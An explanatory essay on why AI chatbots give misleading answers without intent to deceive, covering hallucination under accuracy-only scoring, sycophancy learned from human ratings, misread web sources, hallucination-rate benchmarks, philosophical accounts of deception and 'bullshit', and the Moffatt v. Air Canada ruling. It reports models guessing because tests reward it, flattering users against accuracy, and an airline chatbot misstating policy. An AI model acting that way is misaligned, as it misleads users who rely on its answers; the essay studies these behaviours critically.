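# Harm from misleading AI answers that nobody meant to deceive, and why people believe them

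## How chatbot answers go wrong without anyone meaning them to

AI systems that write text sometimes mislead people even though neither the system nor the company behind it meant to deceive anyone. In February 2025, people who searched Google for "bees in my computer" could get a summary stating as fact that microscopic bees power computers. It appeared above the ordinary results and came from AI Overviews, a Google feature that writes a short answer to a query and adds links. Alex Reviews Tech's *No, your computer isn't powered by tiny microscopic bees* identifies the likely source as an April Fool's post from 2021. The site's author got the same answer when he searched from Australia, though results seemed to vary by country. He did not report that anyone had been harmed, and he doubted that many people would search for those words unless they had a real infestation.

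A false claim reached the public even though Google did not want to mislead its users and whoever wrote the joke presumably expected readers not to take it seriously.

Such an answer hurts someone only if a reader believes it and acts on it, and the action turns out badly. As far as anyone has reported, nobody believed the answer about the bees. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* recounts that in 2024 the same feature advised people to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on, and to eat one rock a day. Following either piece of advice would be a bad idea, but both are so absurd that nearly everyone would probably disbelieve them. A wrong date or dosage doesn't look odd, so a reader can believe it, act on it and be harmed.

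Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, borrows two terms from communication research to divide the same process into "supply", which is how messages are produced, and "demand", which is how people interpret and react to them. The first step of the chain is therefore supply, and the rest is demand. Shao's supply side covers gaps in human knowledge, missing or biased data, opaque models and weak checks on their output. The demand side covers individual readers, the groups in which they share messages, and institutions such as the news media. Shao concedes that the two overlap in practice. A vague or contradictory question makes a false answer more likely, so readers can help produce the false answers they go on to believe.

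Misinformation, in Shao's broad sense, is any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the reason. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. A hallucination is a plausible answer from a language model that contains invented or inaccurate information. Shao wavers on whether hallucinations are a kind of misinformation or something separate, but they fit the broad definition, though their origin is unusual. "Misleading output" is a wider term, since a true statement can also mislead, for instance by omitting the one exception that applies to the reader. Accounts differ on whether an error that nobody intended can count as deception.

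### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other strings of characters. That is how Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

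A chatbot writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. In the training stage called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous collection of text. Nothing in pretraining checks whether a sentence is true. A sentence, true or false, gets its probability from its resemblance to the text in the collection.

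A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a rater would like. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model. This makes chatbots far more useful and, on the whole, more accurate, because raters often prefer a correct answer. But the procedure rewards answers for winning raters' approval, and raters can prefer a false answer to a true one.

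Many chatbots also search the web. The system fetches pages that match the question and adds their text to the model's input before the model starts to write.

### Guessing

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found similar behavior in AI Overviews that April. Anyone could type an invented saying followed by the word "meaning" and get an explanation. When he tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", which he had just made up, AI Overviews explained it as a saying about the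 limits of good intentions.

"Guessing" here means giving a specific answer that is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two parts, the first about pretraining and the second about the tests developers use to compare finished models.

Models can write false things even if every sentence in their training text is true. False statements in that text, the usual explanation, account for some of the errors. But some facts are rare or missing. Einstein's birthday appears in the text many times, while an obscure person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never, and no pattern in language lets anyone work out a missing date. A model that has learned the form of such sentences will still complete "was born on" with a date, and all but one of the possible dates are wrong.

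Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous. Suppose half the statements in a test set are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can be used to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. The bound is approximate because it includes two correction terms, both small in cases like birthdays, where the possible errors far outnumber the valid answers. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts badly and must therefore make many errors when it writes.

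As a rule of thumb, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

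The rule gives only a lower bound, and it leaves some errors unexplained. Titles of books and articles tend to recur in many places, so few should appear only once, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suspect a different cause for these, which is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Later training could in principle fix these errors by getting the model to say "I don't know". The second part of the argument attributes its only partial success to how models are tested. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and a blank scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable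 model that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and a blank is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Most tests of language models mark answers simply as right or wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists some of the field's most widely cited tests as examples, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. This marking can rank a model above another that makes fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined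 to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four models that were at the frontier at the time. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they did not. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers had been right. GPT-5 went from 49% correct to 42%, and Grok 4 from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. But when each error carries a one-point penalty, the remedy improves the score, and GPT-5's average rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

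This is good evidence that the usual scoring works against caution. It is weaker evidence about what companies have done, because nobody in the experiment was choosing a model for release. Most of the people who made the argument worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that evaluations keep rewarding a behaviour that pretraining has already produced. That seems right, given how much weight developers put on these scores when they choose data and methods.

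Researchers disagree somewhat about whether hallucination is inevitable. Shao calls it structurally inevitable, and the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper suggests the same. But the proofs concern models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. Further training can move a real model some way in that direction, though the model will then also withhold some right answers. How far to move it is largely the developer's decision.

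### Sycophancy

Models guess to fill gaps in their training text. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, can make an answer wrong even when the model would otherwise have got it right.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users comes from the rating stage. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will surely clear up a cold, and asks if that's right. One candidate answer warmly agrees, and another explains that colds are viral and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. A rater who knows the medicine will choose the second. A rater who shares the user's belief, or who finds the first answer more pleasant to read and does not check it, will choose the first. If raters choose the agreeable answer often enough, the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, and training then pushes every later answer towards it. This can happen without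 any rater wanting flattery or any developer asking for it.

The classic evidence is from 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed data on which answers people preferred. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The chatbots of that time have since been replaced, so the finding doesn't measure how much current ones flatter. But training can produce the same problem in any model if it rewards approval from people who cannot or do not check the answers.

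Raters' preferences also encourage chatbots to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices inherits that preference. An honest "I'm not sure" can therefore score poorly both with raters and on tests.

### Bad or misread sources

The bees answer came from a page that made the claim, so it was neither a guess nor flattery. The system repeated the claim without the one piece of context that mattered, the date of publication. Something similar happened to Ben Black, a Welsh journalist who in 2020 wrote an April Fool's article for the community site Cwmbran Life, claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True* reports that Black was shocked to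 find AI Overviews presenting this as fact, and that he then changed the article to label it clearly as a joke.

Web search is a sensible remedy for guessing, because a model that finds the right page doesn't need to guess. But errors on the page, or in the model's reading of it, then pass into the answer. Odd questions are probably the most exposed to this problem. Few serious pages discuss bees inside computers, for example, so the closest match may well be a joke. Shao adds that retrieved sources may conflict, and that somebody may plant false material for a system to find. That person does intend to deceive, though the chatbot and its maker do not. More slowly, AI-written errors also get onto the web and from there into the training data of later models.

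The made-up saying about the swan and the story about the bees came from the same product, and people tend to call both "hallucinations", but they need different remedies. A system that declined to answer whenever it found no support would have avoided the error about the swan saying. It might still have repeated the bee story, because a page supported it. Google called the 2024 errors isolated incidents and, according to press reports, removed embarrassing results by hand, which deals with the cases that users notice and post about.

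### How often current models guess

The best current figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of the same name, which consists of hard factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models get no web search or other tools.

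Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's top model therefore guessed more readily than its predecessor, a year after OpenAI's researchers had explained why guessing persists.

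The rate ranges from 4% to 59% among leading models, which suggests that heavy guessing is not a fixed property of the technology. It can also vary with a single model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort but only 4% at medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The table lists the hallucination rate separately from the share of all answers that are wrong, because the two are easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The figures marked "about" are calculated from that score or from the hallucination rate.

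| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. Someone who can check every answer may want the model with the most right answers. Someone who can't is probably better off with Gemini 4 Argon, which left about half the questions without a full answer and got very few wrong.

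When the test first appeared in 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, and the best net score of any model was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The best is now 67. The old and new figures are not exactly comparable, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and corrected others (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If anything, the rise in the best score understates how much more the models now know.

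The rate is also a poor guide to how often chatbots err in ordinary use. Everyday questions are mostly easier than these, and many chatbots can look things up. Shao cites one study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. On the other hand, few users tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, as the test does, and models may well guess more without that instruction. The figures do not cover sycophancy or misread web pages. And since another model grades the answers, the figures do not measure whether a person would have believed the wrong ones.

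## Where error ends and deception begins

Suppose a woman is selling a used car. If she tells a buyer that it has never been in an accident, knowing that it has, she is lying. If she relies on incorrect papers and tells him it has had only one owner, she has made an honest error. If she truthfully says that it passed its inspection in March but doesn't mention the engine trouble that began in April, she has not lied, but the buyer will probably believe that the engine is fine. She has misled him with a true statement, and because she did it on purpose, most people would say that she also deceived him.

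Now suppose that only her husband drives the car and she knows nothing about the engine trouble. The same sentence about the inspection would mislead the buyer just as badly, but it would be odd to call it deception. Misleading someone means leading them to a false belief, so it depends only on the effect. Whether the seller lied, deceived or made a mistake also depends on what she knew and what she was trying to do. Anyone can observe how a chatbot's answer affects its readers, but it is much less clear what, if anything, in the chatbot corresponds to the seller's knowledge and aims.

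Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out. On the standard definition, which *Lying and Deception* gives, you lie if you say something you believe to be false and intend to deceive someone by it. Some philosophers drop the second condition. For example, a student who denies cheating to a teacher who has just watched the video of it still seems to be lying, even with no hope of fooling her. The disagreement hardly matters here, because both definitions require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. When DeepSeek answered that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy", nothing suggested that the model contained the right answer and gave a different one.

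A lie also has to be a statement. Nobody can lie by omission, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, so the seller's silence about April is not a lie. The philosopher Joseph Ellin counts such silences as deception. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* lists true statements that mislead, actions that give a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information from someone who then draws a false conclusion. Ellin also thinks deception can be inadvertent. Most definitions are meant to exclude plain accidents, but they do so in different ways.

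### Intentions, functions and goals

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes the philosopher James Mahon's wording of the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, the seller who trusted the wrong papers did not deceive anyone, because she believed what she said. Neither did the seller who knew nothing about the engine.

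Under this definition, a chatbot's misleading answer either isn't deception or can't be classified, because researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs and intentions. Part of the case for beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers feed a model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a second, simpler program to tell from that activity which statements were true. If the program succeeds, the activity carries information about truth, but researchers disagree about whether that amounts to belief.

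The functional account defines deception without reference to intentions. Behavior is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, and its function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or survived. The idea comes from biology. Female *Photuris* fireflies can imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* fireflies and eat the males that approach. The female presumably has no idea that she is fooling them, but the flash brings her food only by misleading the males, and that is why the behavior has persisted. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives a leopard alarm also misleads its neighbors, but it has made an error, because honest alarms did not spread by misleading anyone.

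Defenders of the functional account extend it to people. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils, which made them more attractive to men. The extract plausibly worked by giving a false impression of sexual arousal, which also widens the pupils. The women could not have known this, so on the functional account they were deceptive without intending to be. A television presenter who wears make-up to look younger, and thinks of it only as part of the job, is deceptive too, which many people will find hard to accept. The account is still attractive for AI because training is a selection process. Developers reinforce some answers over others, so a chatbot's habits can have functions even if it has no mind.

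In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung uses "goals" in a minimal sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps to explain and predict what it does. Dung then compares the systems that meet this condition on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. These criteria concern what a system can do and do not directly settle whether a particular answer was deceptive.

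Thormann objects that definitions of this kind, if they have to do that job as well, cannot reliably distinguish deception from error. In Thormann's example it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday, and she tells John to hurry because they have a seminar on Tuesdays. He laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates this, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday too. Mary caused John's false belief because his believing it would stop the teasing. Judged by her goals she is a deceiver, even though she has obviously just made a mistake.

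Suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but a model has picked up from internet forums that there is one. Suppose also that its internal activity marks this claim as true in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France". A user asks whether the emoji exists, and the model says yes. When she asks for a source, it links to a forum post, which convinces her. If the model has the goal of getting good feedback, her false belief serves that goal. But the answer matched what the model represented as true.

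This is a good objection, though it may be easier to answer than Thormann suggests. Mary's phone would have stopped the teasing just as well if it really had been Tuesday, and the link would have satisfied the user just as well if the emoji had existed. Neither success depends on the belief being false. The firefly's success does, because no mate is waiting. A behavioral definition could require this kind of dependence, and it would then count the firefly as deceptive but not Mary or the chatbot.

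Thormann prefers to look inside the system, and defines a narrower concept, "strategic deception", with three conditions. The system's behavior must cause a false belief or prevent a true one. The system must have an internal state that works like a belief that the claim is false. The behavior must also come from a state that works like a desire for the listener to believe the claim, and another that works like a belief that the behavior will achieve this. These states can be very simple. Even a thermostat has something like a belief about the temperature and something like a desire to change it, but it cannot deceive strategically because it has no states about what other people believe.

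This gives the right result for the seahorse. It also excludes an opossum that plays dead by reflex, which many people would call deceptive, so an answer that isn't strategic deception may still be a simpler kind of deception. Applying it requires finding the relevant states inside the model, which is much harder than reading its answers.

### Is it bullshit?

Some philosophers call what chatbots do "bullshit" rather than "error" or "deception", borrowing the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) illustrates the difference with politicians. A lying politician wants voters to believe something he knows to be false, while a bullshitting politician may have no idea what is true and just wants to seem competent.

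In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter need not deceive people about the facts but does try to deceive them about "his enterprise", by passing his talk off as an attempt to inform them. Elsewhere, Frankfurt seems to require only indifference to truth. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater therefore split the idea in two when they applied it to ChatGPT in 2024. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is an utterance produced without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit adds the attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to.

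Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to say what is true, so it is indifferent to the truth.
4. If it has intentions, its design shows what they are. Its makers built it to continue a text in a human-looking way, so it aims to be convincing and not to be accurate.
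5. In both cases it is indifferent to the truth, so what it produces is bullshit.

Unlike a rock, which also doesn't care about the truth, an AI model produces sentences that look like claims about the world. The conclusion that its answers are bullshit covers correct answers as well as wrong ones, since a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance.

The argument for hard bullshit also requires that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that a function acquired through something like selection is close enough to an intention. If both premises hold, ChatGPT tries to pass for something with beliefs and an agenda of its own. Hicks and his colleagues make this argument more cautiously because it depends on disputed theories of mind. It is close to the functional account of deception, but the deception is about what the speaker is trying to do rather than about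 the facts.

Premise 4 is the weakest. It is a fair description of pretraining, but developers then train models further, partly to answer correctly and to admit ignorance. On Artificial Analysis's hard questions, Gemini 4 Argon rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. It could hardly have done so if the truth of an answer had no effect on whether the model gave it. A defender can reply that the developers care about the truth and the model still doesn't. But then the argument depends entirely on premise 3, which applies equally to a pocket calculator. A calculator has no intentions and displays what look like claims about sums, yet few people would call those claims bullshit.

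Landes argues that a lie can be informative if you know the liar's habits. If a friend who always understates how long he slept tells you three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. If he were bullshitting instead, you could infer nothing. Landes concludes that people should use chatbots only for things they can check for themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs. That is sensible advice for anyone who can follow it. But this doesn't mean that unchecked answers are worthless as evidence, and those from the best current models often aren't.

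David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to Hicks and his colleagues in 2025. They agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they look for it in the text rather than in the process that produces it. Wyatt's *Output first* gives their three reasons. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so complete indifference to truth can't be what makes their bad answers bullshit. Second, comparing models to human bullshitters treats the models too much like people, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth and a model perhaps can't. Third, a useful account should count only some answers as bullshit. Wyatt imagines asking ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and getting five that don't exist, then asking Claude to criticize a draft paper and getting objections that improve it. Hicks and his colleagues would have to call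 both answers bullshit, whereas Gunkel and Coghlan can say that only the first is.

The first reason is strong, for much the same reason that premise 4 is weak. The second is weaker, because Hicks and his colleagues define indifference as the mere absence of concern, which does not require a mind. Wyatt does not think the three reasons are decisive. He notes that Gunkel and Coghlan never work out a detailed definition and proposes his own, on which a claim that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

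Wyatt's definition depends only on the output, so it cannot separate bullshit from honest error, and making that distinction was half the reason for introducing the term. If a friend misreads her calendar and tells you the wrong date for a party, her answer does not help your inquiry into when the party is. The definition therefore counts it as bullshit, although she was honest and reasonably careful.

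Another possible test is whether any step in the process assesses the answer for truth before the user sees it. A chatbot is bullshitting by this test if it simply continues the text, but not if it first checks its answer against a reliable source. The explanation that AI Overviews invented for a nonexistent saying counts as bullshit. But the claim about bees in computers came from a joke page, and it's unclear whether finding a page should count as assessing a claim.

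Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier critics, including Gunkel and Coghlan, engage with the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. He tries to do so, and concludes that the argument has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims. He also distinguishes several philosophical theories of what gives a device its function, which seems the right point on which to challenge the argument. A chatbot's function may be to imitate human speech, but companies also sell chatbots as a way to get questions answered, and people use them for that. If design and use fix a device's function, giving correct answers is as plausible a function as sounding human, and the argument for hard bullshit loses its first extra premise.

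Routledge also objects on practical grounds. He presents evidence that calling all chatbot output bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it conflicts with the consensus on good teaching and undermines attempts to reduce harm. In a shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he asks for memorable terms for specific kinds of bad output or use. These objections are relevant because Hicks and his colleagues recommended the word partly because they expected it to inform the public better than "hallucination". They don't show that the word is inaccurate, only that it may be unhelpful.

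"Soft bullshit" fairly describes a guess that no part of the system has checked, but it no longer describes everything chatbots write.

### Banal deception

A product can also give a false impression without making a false claim. A chatbot writes "I", remembers the user's name and apologizes for mistakes. None of this asserts that somebody is there, but users can easily come away feeling that somebody is. The media scholar Simone Natale calls this kind of effect "banal deception". Zhan, Xu and colleagues explain in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that the system needs no motive and no understanding of what its users think. The deception comes from the setting and from ordinary human habits, such as believing what one hears unless something seems off, or treating anything that talks as a person. Designers can arrange the setting to exploit these habits.

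The concept is useful because it directs attention to the product's design rather than the model. A company can choose whether its product has a human name or a warm voice, and it can find out what impression they give. But users take part willingly, and many know they are talking to software. It seems better to reserve "deception" for designs that leave people with a false belief than to apply it to every product that speaks pleasantly.

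Zhan and colleagues use "banal deception" more broadly, for any false, inaccurate or misleading information from a language model. In that sense it means the same as misleading output, and calling it deception adds only an accusation.

### Four test cases

The table applies the accounts to four kinds of answer, on the assumption that current models lack human-like intentions. It applies Dung's condition to single answers, which goes beyond what Dung proposes, and uses the narrower sense of banal deception. Thormann discusses invented facts and flattery directly, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

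| Is it deceptive? | Invented citation | Flattery learned from ratings | True answer that omits the decisive fact | "I am conscious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (traditional) | No | No | No | No |
| Function | Mostly no | Disputed | Mostly no | Depends on why training favored it |
| Own goals (Dung) | Yes, if seeming competent wins approval | Yes, if the false belief wins approval | Yes, if the omission wins approval | Yes, if it is false and wins approval |
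| Strategic (Thormann) | No | Only if the model fits it to what the listener will believe | Only if the model withholds the fact in order to mislead | Only if it is false and the model represents it as false |
| Banal deception (Natale) | No | Partly | No | Yes, together with the design around it |
| *Is it soft bullshit?* (Hicks and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**An invented citation** is mostly an error. Standard tests reward guessing because some guesses turn out to be right. Wrong guesses score nothing, so misleading people is not what reinforces the guessing. Human ratings complicate this, because a rater who doesn't look up a reference may prefer the answer that has one. An invented reference then wins approval only because the rater believes it is real. Thormann makes a similar point, that hallucinations could meet Dung's condition if they make a chatbot seem competent and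 good feedback then reinforces them. How much of the guessing in current models comes from human ratings is unknown.

**A true answer that omits the decisive fact** can do as much damage as a false one. Suppose a user mentions that she takes a blood thinner, and later asks the chatbot what helps with a headache. It says ibuprofen helps and gives the usual dose. Both statements are true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding. A pharmacist who left this out on purpose would be deceiving her, while one who forgot would be negligent. The chatbot is more like the pharmacist who forgot, and some legal scholars call such answers careless speech.

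Christian Tarsney, whose proposal Thormann also criticizes, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This definition does cover the ibuprofen answer, and it describes exactly what went wrong. But it also covers the car seller who knew nothing about the engine, so it is a good definition of misleading statements rather than deceptive ones.

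Omissions may be common. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT, and 53.64% reported over-simplified answers, the most frequently reported kind of "deceptive" information. Outdated information came next at 42.27%. Respondents chose from the researchers' categories and could report only what they had noticed, so the survey cannot show how often answers omit facts without users ever finding out.

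**A chatbot that says it is conscious** raises a different problem, because nobody can say for certain whether the statement is false. The traditional definition and Thormann's both require a false belief, so nobody could show that the chatbot deceives in either sense without first showing that it isn't conscious. It is easier to show that the chatbot doesn't deceive. Under the traditional definition, it is enough that the model has no intentions, and under Thormann's, that nothing inside the model marks the statement as false. The statement can still count as bullshit, even if nobody knows whether the chatbot is conscious. A model may say "I am conscious" because people in its training text say such things, and it would then say so whether or not it was true. The same goes for a chatbot that denies being conscious because its developers trained it to. In both cases the statement is almost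 no evidence of whether the chatbot is conscious. A chatbot's voice, name and use of "I" can also persuade people that it is conscious, even if it never mentions consciousness.

**Flattery** is the hardest of the four. Chatbots learn it because people approve of answers that agree with them. On the functional account, the function of flattering answers is whatever they did during training that made them persist, and the obvious candidate is pleasing people. If that fully explains why they persisted, the false beliefs they cause are a side effect, just as tooth decay is a side effect of the sugar in a cake and not its function.

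But the firefly's flash also brings it food, and on the functional account the flash is deceptive because it brings that food *by* misleading prey. So flattery can please people and still be deceptive, if it pleases them by way of a false belief.

Sometimes a user clearly likes an answer because of the false belief it gives him. Suppose a man shows a chatbot a weak poem, and it tells him that the poem is remarkable. He enjoys the praise because he believes it, and would probably enjoy it much less if he knew that the chatbot told everyone the same thing. The false belief is the means of pleasing him, so the functional account should count the praise as deceptive, whatever the company wanted. Now suppose he is already sure that antibiotics cure colds, and the chatbot agrees. He may like the answer merely because contradiction is unpleasant, and he might have liked it just as much if it had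 not changed his confidence. The answer still does harm if it keeps him from finding out the truth, but its effect on his belief is better described as a side effect of pleasing him.

A flattering chatbot and an honest one both praise good poems and differ only over bad ones, so any advantage the flatterer had in training must have come from its false verdicts. Guessing is different, because its advantage on tests comes from the guesses that are right. Training that rewards flattery therefore does favor falsehood, but this comparison doesn't show whether it favors falsehood because people believe it, as the functional account requires.

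Thormann leans towards not counting sycophancy as deception. It may arise simply because contradicting users led to bad ratings, in which case it is more like the opossum's reflex of playing dead than a plan to make anyone believe something. If a model adjusted its flattery to what each listener was disposed to believe, it could count as strategic deception. The functional account more readily counts sycophancy as deception, because a reflex can have the function of misleading, as the opossum's does.

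When people in the 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues preferred a sycophantic answer to a correct one, it may have fooled them, or they may have liked it without being fooled. The evidence does not yet show which. An experiment could test this by telling some raters the right answer beforehand. If they still preferred the sycophantic answer, it would be pleasing them without misleading them. If the preference disappeared, the answer had won approval because people believed it. The most likely result is a mixture, with praise for people's work closer to deception than agreement with their opinions is.

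A company's position changes once it knows that its model misleads people. Philosophers say that a person "obliquely" intends a consequence that she foresees and accepts for the sake of something else. If a company finds in its own tests that its model misleads people by flattering them, and releases it unchanged because people like it, the company comes close to deceiving them on the intention account, even if the model has no intentions.

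## How unintended errors cause harm, and who is responsible

People can lose money by following a wrong answer even when nobody meant to deceive them. The harm can also reach people who didn't ask the question. A false answer can damage the reputation of the person it describes, and many small errors can together make what everybody reads less reliable.

### People who act on the answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt trusted the chatbot, spent about 1,640 Canadian dollars on two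 full-fare tickets, and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Rivers put the loss at $650.88 and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

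Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website, and held the company responsible for any error there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Little in the decision is therefore specific to AI. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may only have been choosing among prewritten replies.

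Moffatt had a screenshot and two receipts, but most people who follow a wrong answer keep no such records, and many never learn that it was wrong. Researchers therefore usually count wrong answers rather than the people harmed by them.

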